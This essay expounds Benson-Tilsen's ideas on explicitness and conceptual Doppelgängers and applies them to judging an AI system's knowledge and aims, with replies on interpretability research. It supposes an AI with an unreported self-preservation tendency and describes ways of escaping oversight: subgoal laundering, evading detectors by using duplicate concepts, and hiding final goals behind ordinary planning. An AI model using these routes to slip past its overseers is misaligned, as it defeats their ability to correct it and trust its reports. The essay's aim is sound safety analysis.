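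A manager may prefer job applicants who remind her of herself without being aware of it. When a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she sincerely cites his lack of experience, but her answer leaves out much of why she rejected him. If she later notices the preference, she can tell him about it or deliberately hide it, so explicitness helps someone who relies on her word only if she is honest.

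Benson-Tilsen calls this an "instantaneous" notion of honesty because it considers only what a person can express at a given moment. He thinks the full norm also includes a tendency to make things more explicit. Under the full norm, the manager should compare her past hires with the people she turned down, rather than avoid the comparison so that her answers stay sincere. He doesn't say how much effort the norm demands, though it can hardly require people to examine every habit.

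### Conceptual Doppelgängers

Even a truthful report about one concept may mislead if another concept serves some of the same functions in the mind. Benson-Tilsen described this problem in October 2022 in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, which considers someone who watches a mind's thoughts for signs of a harmful plan. A conceptual Doppelgänger of a concept Z is a concept Z′ that serves some of the same functions as Z but is psychically distinct from it. He admits that "psychically distinct" is ambiguous. It may mean that the relation between Z and Z′ isn't transparent, that they are physically separate, that the mind uses them in separate contexts, or that it doesn't explicitly treat them as alike.

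In an old example from philosophy, someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus has two concepts of the planet. She may have years of notes on the evening star and still say sincerely that she has never studied the morning star. Benson-Tilsen also mentions officials who have one idea of an issue for press conferences and another for making decisions.

An observer might look for Doppelgängers by searching the mind for anything that carries much of the same information as Z. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could expose a mind that displays fake thoughts using Z but does its real thinking with an exact duplicate. But most Doppelgängers needn't be so similar to Z. He lists ten features that make them harder to recognise, and gives the example of a mind that calculates how to move objects of a certain density and shape while avoiding any link to the idea of coffee.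 The other illustrations in the table extend this example.

| Feature of Z′ | How it might look if Z is the concept of a coffee cup |
|---|---|
| Partial | Knowledge of the cup's weight and nothing else |
| Implicit | A hand's habit of reaching for the handle |
| Diffuse | Scraps of knowledge spread over pouring, carrying and washing up |
| Encrypted | Notes about the cup in a private code |
| Externalized | A ring on the desk that marks where the cup goes |
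| Reconstructed when needed | Conclusions worked out afresh each time from facts about containers |
| Structurally deep | A physical theory in which nothing resembles an everyday cup |
| Built in for specific purposes | A reflex that catches falling cups and does nothing else |
| In another language or differently divided concepts | "An object of this density and shape" |
| Confined to separate contexts | One concept for use at home and another for use at work |

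Benson-Tilsen expects that punishing a mind for thinking about something would produce Doppelgängers, because the mind would look for the closest unpunished way of understanding it. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version compared this to how people replace an offensive word with another, which eventually becomes offensive too.

Doppelgängers can also arise with no pressure to hide anything. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a person can picture how to undo a transformation of the plane and has also written a program that inverts matrices, but doesn't connect the two. His formula, (A − λI)⁻¹ for solving Av = λv, contains a slip, since A − λI has no inverse when that equation has a nonzero solution. A simpler matrix makes the same point:

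    S = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]        S⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

S is a shear that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y, y), so points above the horizontal axis slide to the right, and higher points slide further. For example, it moves (2, 3) to (5, 3). S⁻¹ slides the points back, returning (5, 3) to (2, 3). Suppose a bug makes the program drop the minus sign and give S as its own inverse. This "inverse" would move (5, 3) further right, to (8, 3). Anyone who pictured the shear would see the mistake at once, but the programmer may accept the output because she doesn't think of matrices as movements while programming. An observer who tested only her program would underestimate what she knows about inverses.

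### One thing for each element

"Explicitness" adds that Doppelgängers require inexplicitness, because the mind hasn't separated out the work that two elements share. Suppose the shop's program stores the tax rate as 10% at the checkout, while its invoices multiply prices by 1.1. If the rate rises to 12%, a programmer who searches for "10%" will correct the checkout and miss the invoices. Using a single shared rate would remove the problem, and an index would remove most of it, since anyone who found one number would see a note pointing to the other. Benson-Tilsen says that with good indexing there are effectively no Doppelgängers, at least in the strongest sense.

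The opposite difficulty arises when one element does several jobs. Benson-Tilsen connects it to the "X-and-only-X" problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Checking that the program solves cubes is easy, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. In a reply on the same page, Paul Christiano, whose approach Yudkowsky was criticising, agrees that the problem is hard. He hopes to have a more capable system examine the weaker one's reasoning for such side effects, and to look separately for situations where the weaker one is likely to behave badly.

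Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem concerns what an AI's output was optimised to do. Benson-Tilsen recasts it as a problem about understanding. A mind may understand several things through one element, so it is hard to know everything it understands through that element, or what it is thinking about when using it. He describes this problem and Doppelgängers as "a sort of dual". With Doppelgängers, the mind understands one thing, such as coffee, through several elements, so it is hard to know everything it understands about coffee, or whether it is thinking about coffee at all.

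Both difficulties occur together in what he calls crosshatch Doppelgängers. These are two distinct sets of elements whose combinations can play overlapping roles, even if no single element in one set matches any in the other. A sentence and its translation can be related in this way, as can two descriptions of a position. One walker might say that a hut is 3 km east and 4 km north, and another that it is 5 km away, about 37° east of north. The descriptions are equivalent, but "5 km" depends on both "3 km east" and "4 km north", so it corresponds to neither alone. An index could link each number to both numbers in the other description, but couldn't match them one to one.

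Benson-Tilsen ends "Explicitness" with a wish for a mind without these complications. For each thing it understood, the mind would have one central explicit element with one word attached. It would use that word whenever it thought about the thing, and would index everything it knew about the thing under that word. Every element would do "X and only X for some X". He thinks such a mind is improbable and gives crosshatch Doppelgängers as an example of why. The two walkers show why more explicitness might not produce such a mind. Someone who knows both systems and can convert between them no longer has two disconnected ways of thinking about the hut, so nothing about its position is hidden. She still has good reason to keep both, since distances east and north are convenient for reading a map and a bearing is convenient for following a compass.

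## What this implies for judging an AI system's knowledge and aims

"Explicitness" doesn't mention AI systems or goals. Anyone who applies it to them has to draw on Benson-Tilsen's companion essays and his comments on other people's posts, where he worries about a capable AI system whose makers can't tell what it knows or what it is trying to achieve.

### Denials and missing concepts

In his essay on Doppelgängers, Benson-Tilsen imagines a case much like blindsight. Someone with a brain lesion says she can't see the coffee cup in front of her, then reaches straight for its handle, so her denial, though sincere, is a poor guide to what she knows.

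An AI system could be in a similar position. Suppose it tends to favour plans that keep it running, and this tendency affects its choices but is available to few of its other parts. If its developers ask whether it cares about continuing to run, it can answer only from what is available to its speech, so it could honestly say "no" and still have the tendency. The developers might also search its internal workings for a concept of self-preservation and find none in use. The tendency could still be there, because it may consist of many small habits of ranking plans, none of which looks like the concept they searched for.

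How reassuring these checks are depends on how often such tendencies are explicit, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 systems have the tendency, and that an honest interview reveals the tendency in 4 of those 10 and produces no false positives among the other 90. Then 6 of the 96 systems that pass have the tendency, so the risk for a system that passes has fallen only from 10% to about 6%.

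Suppose the interview is followed by an inspection of the internals that would also catch 4 of the 10 if used alone. If the two checks fail independently, about 3.6 systems with the tendency get past both, and the risk drops below 4%. But "Explicitness" gives a reason to doubt that independence. Structure that a system can't draw on when it speaks also tends to be harder for outsiders to recognise. In the worst case, the inspection catches the same 4 systems as the interview and doesn't lower the risk any further.

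Developers can also watch what the system does. Structure that steers a system affects its behaviour, even if it is otherwise dark matter. If a system keeps choosing plans that keep it running, that is evidence about its aims, whatever it says about itself. Inexplicitness is therefore a smaller obstacle for someone who can run many well-chosen tests than for someone who can only ask questions. But behaviour can also be hard to interpret for a reason unrelated to inexplicitness.

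### Understood actions and unknown ends

Benson-Tilsen argues that an observer may understand every step an agent takes and still not know what the steps are ultimately for. He gives the example of a farmer who turns the earth, sows seed, pulls weeds and fences out wild animals. Each step makes it more certain that the farmer is growing crops, but none shows whether the farmer means to eat them or sell them.

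The observer does have some clues about the larger goal. Benson-Tilsen lists five. The third and fourth illustrations here are additions to his.

| Clue | How it might work with the farmer |
|---|---|
| What the subgoal is useful for | Crops are good for eating and selling, so both become likelier |
| What the subgoal would interfere with | Someone determined not to feed a regime that seizes harvests wouldn't grow any |
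| The particular version of the subgoal | A large field of one variety suggests a buyer |
| What the smaller steps help or hinder | A road to the field would also help with deliveries |
| What the steps reveal about the agent | Planning that starts from the big picture may go with larger ambitions |

The third clue weakens when different versions of a thing are easy to exchange, or "fungible". A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency at the airport is probably planning some small purchases. If shops everywhere accepted every currency, her choice of currency wouldn't indicate her plans. Benson-Tilsen adds that agents often have reason to make their resources more exchangeable. People have done this with energy. A medieval farmer could hardly use his ox in place of his woodpile, or the reverse, but people can now store, transport and convert energy in ways he couldn't.

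The first clue is weak for what AI researchers call convergent instrumental goals, which many agents would pursue as means to very different ends. Money and computing power are plausible examples. Learning that an agent wants money rules out very few of the ends it might have.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that most of what an observer sees will be of this kind, and explains why with a puzzle about buses. Buses arrive at random, one every six minutes on average, and passengers arrive at the stop at a steady rate. Any bus that follows a gap of more than six minutes is overcrowded. Measure the gaps in units of six minutes, so that a gap of length x has probability density e⁻ˣ. The share of buses that are overcrowded is

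∫₁^∞ e⁻ˣ dx = 1/e ≈ 37%

The number of passengers on a bus is proportional to the gap before it, so the share of passengers who find themselves on an overcrowded bus is

∫₁^∞ x e⁻ˣ dx = 2/e ≈ 74%

A bus company can truthfully say that most of its buses aren't overcrowded even when most of its passengers complain that theirs was, because the overcrowded buses carry more people. Similarly, a few shared subgoals can account for much of what agents pursue. Suppose ten agents all want money, and each also wants one thing that none of the others want. Only one of these eleven subgoals is shared, but it accounts for ten of the twenty cases in which an agent is pursuing a subgoal. An agent with alarming ends may therefore spend much of its time doing what a harmless agent would do.

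Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know how far an agent could get in this way, but he suspects it could get most of the way to almost any goal. His main reason is that the hard part of achieving something is usually having the right ideas, and good ideas tend to be useful for many purposes. He says this last part of the essay is the least worked out, though probably the most important.

Training against visible bad aims could make matters worse. As with punished thoughts, if developers penalise a system for visibly pursuing a goal, it may drop the goal, or it may find a route to it that their detector doesn't flag. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "subgoal laundering" for cases where the system follows the same plan for getting money or influence that an acceptable system would follow, so every step looks acceptable.

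The argument shows that hidden ends are possible, but not that they are common. It also applies mainly to the period before an agent acts on its ends. The farmer's purpose becomes clear to everyone once the crops are eaten or taken to market. For an AI system, learning its ends this late is reassuring only if people can still reverse what it does at that stage.

### Why explicit subgoals would not be enough

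Suppose a system's subgoals were all fully explicit and it reported them honestly. It might say that it was raising money to buy computers and buying computers to do research. Even if all of this were true, its developers would still need to know what the research was for.

A capable mind may have good reason to keep its everyday planning separate from its final goals. Benson-Tilsen points out that planning is easier if a mind doesn't have to keep checking whether each plan endangers what it ultimately cares about. It could set up its planning so that the plans are unlikely to interfere with any goal, then let it run with little supervision. Someone who watched only the planning would learn little about the final goals.

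This arrangement is awkward for the definition of explicitness, which requires an element to be available to other elements only "when suitable". If the planner works well without access to the final goal, there is no good reason for the two to be related. The mind could then be as explicit as the definition requires while its planning revealed almost nothing about its purpose. An observer needs the final goal to be available for reporting, but that availability may be of no use to the mind itself, and the system could still lie about the goal.

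More explicitness may also help a goal-pursuing part of a mind take over knowledge that the rest of the mind built up for other purposes. Writing as TsviBT in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, Benson-Tilsen defends the worry that such a takeover could happen, and calls explicitness "a very strong general tendency" in minds. He compares the mind to a car that moves under its own power, which presumably has removable parts that store and release energy. He doubts that a mind would be so tangled that a newcomer could use it only in the normal way. If he is right, the same tidy structure that helps an honest inspector would also help the part that was taking over. He doesn't measure how strong the tendency is.

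### What in a mind determines its effects

The arguments so far assume that a mind has a final goal somewhere in it, which it either reveals or conceals. In June 2023, Benson-Tilsen questioned that assumption by asking what a mind must be like for any part of it to determine the mind's ultimate effects on the world. He coined three terms from Greek roots to name the parts of an answer.

A "telopheme" is the element that specifies the effects. In a simple theoretical agent, this would be the utility function, which ranks possible outcomes. A "telophore" is the smallest set of other elements that makes the specification effective. A "telotect" is whatever builds both.

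A household thermostat is a rough analogy. The dial specifies a temperature, but only because a sensor, some wiring and a boiler turn its setting into heat. Someone who examined a disconnected dial would learn nothing about how warm any house would be. The sensor's current reading isn't part of the smallest set, since the sensor will supply a new one whenever needed. Benson-Tilsen similarly leaves out knowledge that a mind will clearly acquire anyway. In this analogy, the telotect would be the manufacturer and the electrician.

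Benson-Tilsen argues that if a person can change anything in an AI system that accepts correction, nothing inside the system explains by itself what it will eventually do, because every part is subject to that person's scrutiny. The telophore, which is whatever determines the system's eventual effects, then includes the person as well as the machine. Inspecting the machine alone would miss part of it.

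Benson-Tilsen thinks that humans have no telopheme, "at least not yet", and that other minds may not start with one. Asking such a mind for its final goal would be like asking where the thermostat is in a house heated by several stoves. The people in the house may keep the temperature fairly steady, but no single part of the house specifies that temperature.

Benson-Tilsen later wrote, in reply to a comment, that the concepts in this scheme "don't really work" as he had laid them out. People can value a way of doing things as well as an outcome. Someone who values democracy, for example, cares about how a country reaches its decisions, so what she wants is hard to separate from the means of pursuing it.

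In another reply he describes picking blueberries and asks where in him the value of blueberries lies. The circuits that control his hands have adapted to their shape, and his vision has learned to pick out the berries. He couldn't care about blueberries without being able to refer to them, and he refers to them partly by seeing and handling them, so these abilities aren't merely tools of some deeper preference. He concludes that values are essentially diasystemic, meaning spread through many coordinated parts of a mind.

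If values are diasystemic, and diasystemic structure tends to be inexplicit, then a mind's values should be among the things it is worst at reporting. This argument links Benson-Tilsen's work on goals to "Explicitness" more directly than anything in the essay itself. Both premises are plausible, but neither is firmly established. A person can also know that she likes blueberries without knowing how the liking works. For many purposes, an AI's developers would need to know only what it values.

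### The hash table in the ruins

Developers who can't rely on a system's reports might hope to read its values directly from its internals. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and its activations are the numbers it produces along the way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the network is doing from these numbers and from the network's fixed settings. Since developers can record all of them, it seems that the system's values must be somewhere in that record.

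Benson-Tilsen argues against relying on this in a dialogue from April 2024, which he calls a koan. An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and can watch its memory change. The computer's program uses a data structure no human has thought of. To see how hard the explorer's task is, the speakers consider an easier version, in which someone called Green, who has never heard of hash tables, watches an ordinary computer use one.

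A hash table stores each item in a slot calculated from the item's name, so the computer can find the item again without searching. If the table has ten slots, one rule for choosing the slot is to add up the alphabet positions of the name's letters and use the last digit of the sum. Another rule does the same but counts the first letter three times.

| Name | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
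| Ann | 1 + 14 + 14 = 29, slot 9 | 3 + 14 + 14 = 31, slot 1 |
| Bob | 2 + 15 + 2 = 19, slot 9 | 6 + 15 + 2 = 23, slot 3 |
| Eve | 5 + 22 + 5 = 32, slot 2 | 15 + 22 + 5 = 42, slot 2 |

Ann and Bob collide under the first rule, so the program has to keep both in slot 9, but they don't collide under the second. Someone who could see only which slots were full would find slots 2 and 9 full under the first rule and slots 1, 2 and 3 under the second, although the table holds the same three people and works in the same way. Real programs often change both the rule and the table's location in memory each time they start. Green could collect many recordings without finding the simple idea behind them.

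One speaker in the dialogue suggests looking for correlations and testing hypotheses against the recordings. The other, who speaks for something close to Benson-Tilsen's own view, doesn't deny that this would work eventually, but objects that Green would discard any idea that didn't soon improve the predictions, and the right idea may need a long time to develop before it predicts anything. Predicting something well also isn't the same as understanding it. A detailed physical simulation of a pocket calculator could predict everything it displays without helping anyone see that it adds. Someone who understands hash tables can build one from scratch, adapt the idea to a new problem and explain it to others in a few paragraphs.

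The dialogue recommends that Green set aside the mysterious computer and program another one to be useful to a large business or scientific project. Green will eventually need to look things up quickly and will probably invent something like a hash table. Green can then return to the mysterious computer knowing what to look for. For minds, the equivalent is to study one's own thinking, deliberately change how one thinks, and work out general principles from what happens.

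Green's advantage on returning is a case of gemini modeling, since Green's own thinking would now use the idea. But the recommendation is much easier to follow for hash tables than for minds. Green knows that the object is a computer and can get another one to practise on. A person who studies her own mind is practising on a human mind, and an AI system may have solved the same problems differently. The cognitive realms that Benson-Tilsen considered possible in 2022 would make this difficulty worse.

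### Replies from people who would start with the data

Dmitry Vaintrob answered the koan in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*. He calls the piece great but agrees with only about half of it. He offers physics as a counterexample, since the laws of nature turned out to be about as alien as anything could be, and physicists still worked them out, mostly by gathering data, adjusting old models and looking for what didn't fit.

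Vaintrob's main example is quantum mechanics. From 1900 to 1925, physicists used a patchwork of rules about which orbits an electron could occupy. Everyone admitted the rules didn't really make sense, but they matched many experiments. Werner Heisenberg then reworked a table of numbers from this theory into a matrix and found the matrix explained many separate results at once. In Vaintrob's account, the new concept came out of the sloppy theory, so physicists didn't need to have it first. Vaintrob adds that physicists can reach the same theory by several routes, so their starting point matters less than the koan implies.

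Readers of *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* suggested that physics might be unusually easy because physicists can get almost unlimited data, test their ideas easily, and often understand a large system from its parts. Knowing how a single neuron behaves, by contrast, explains much less about a group of neurons. One reply was that neural network research has even more data and easier tests, but has more complicated goals and lends itself less to elegant mathematics.

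The example of physics is good evidence that new concepts can come from patient work on data, but it is a weaker answer to Benson-Tilsen, who complains mainly about speed. In the comments on the koan, he says that research such as the study of grammar might be among the best approaches to understanding minds if people had 300 years, but not if they have 30. The old quantum theory alone took 25 years, with some of the best physicists in the world working on it.

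In the same comments, Benson-Tilsen says he is suspicious of phenomena that are easy to read. They are easy to read because they connect with many familiar things, so they are likely to be some distance from whatever is unfamiliar at the core. This is close to his definition of explicitness, applied to what an observer can see. Someone inspecting a system naturally finds its explicit parts first and may mistake them for the whole system.

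A commenter who works on theories of the brain saw more value in imperfect categories, arguing that Darwin would have had a much harder time without the concepts of species and life cycle, which earlier naturalists worked out without knowing the mechanism behind them. Benson-Tilsen answered that people are making progress far too slowly and should put much more of their effort into questioning basic assumptions and into theory based on introspection.

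In the 2024 discussion under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a commenter named Bloom argued that interpretability researchers could work on problems close to the hard part of alignment, such as identifying which concepts a system uses. Benson-Tilsen called this work, as researchers actually do it, "pretty useless". In his view, they look for concepts they already recognise because those are easier to find. As far as he knew, they weren't trying to avoid the Doppelgänger problem or deal with diasystemic novelty. He later made an exception for research on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get a system to report what it knows. He said that the statement of this task includes the Doppelgänger problem, though perhaps no proposed solution does.

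Two commenters objected in *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. One said that Doppelgängers were already a fairly standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. Benson-Tilsen asked how people had responded to the criticism, and the commenter could point to a promising direction but no clear progress yet. The other, whom Benson-Tilsen calls sname, saw no reason why experiments couldn't address the problem. Researchers could compare the features learned by a network trained on images with those learned by one trained on text, and sname would be very surprised if they matched one to one. Sname estimated that only 100 to 1,000 people in the world did interpretability research as a job, so perhaps nobody had run such experiments yet.

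That is a fair reply to the claim that such problems can't be studied by experiment, but it doesn't show that anyone had solved them. Benson-Tilsen also objected that language models aren't minds and so are the wrong thing to study. He was talking about the models of 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since, and extending the objection to them would take a new argument.

Benson-Tilsen sketched one experiment directly relevant to explicitness. It involves a mind that spends its time gambling and predicting simple physical systems but has no explicit idea of Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. An interpreter with access to only some of the mind's internals has to notice that Bayesian reasoning is developing in many places before the mind makes it explicit. Benson-Tilsen considers even this an easy version, because the interpreter already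 knows what Bayesian reasoning is. Sname was interested, though the project seemed too large for a pilot study, and Benson-Tilsen said he preferred theory anyway.

Benson-Tilsen's preference for theory based on introspection is in tension with his account of inexplicit structure. Sname objected that people's impressions of their own thinking are often wrong, and "Explicitness" gives a reason to expect this, since whatever is unavailable to a person's reflection will also be missing from her theory of mind. Benson-Tilsen replied that introspection is difficult but still provides feedback. He wants people to change their thinking as well as watch it, as a mechanic learns what a car part does by replacing it with a different one. Kirsh's cook, for example, might not notice how much she relies on the feel of her spatula until she tries to flip an egg with an unfamiliar one.
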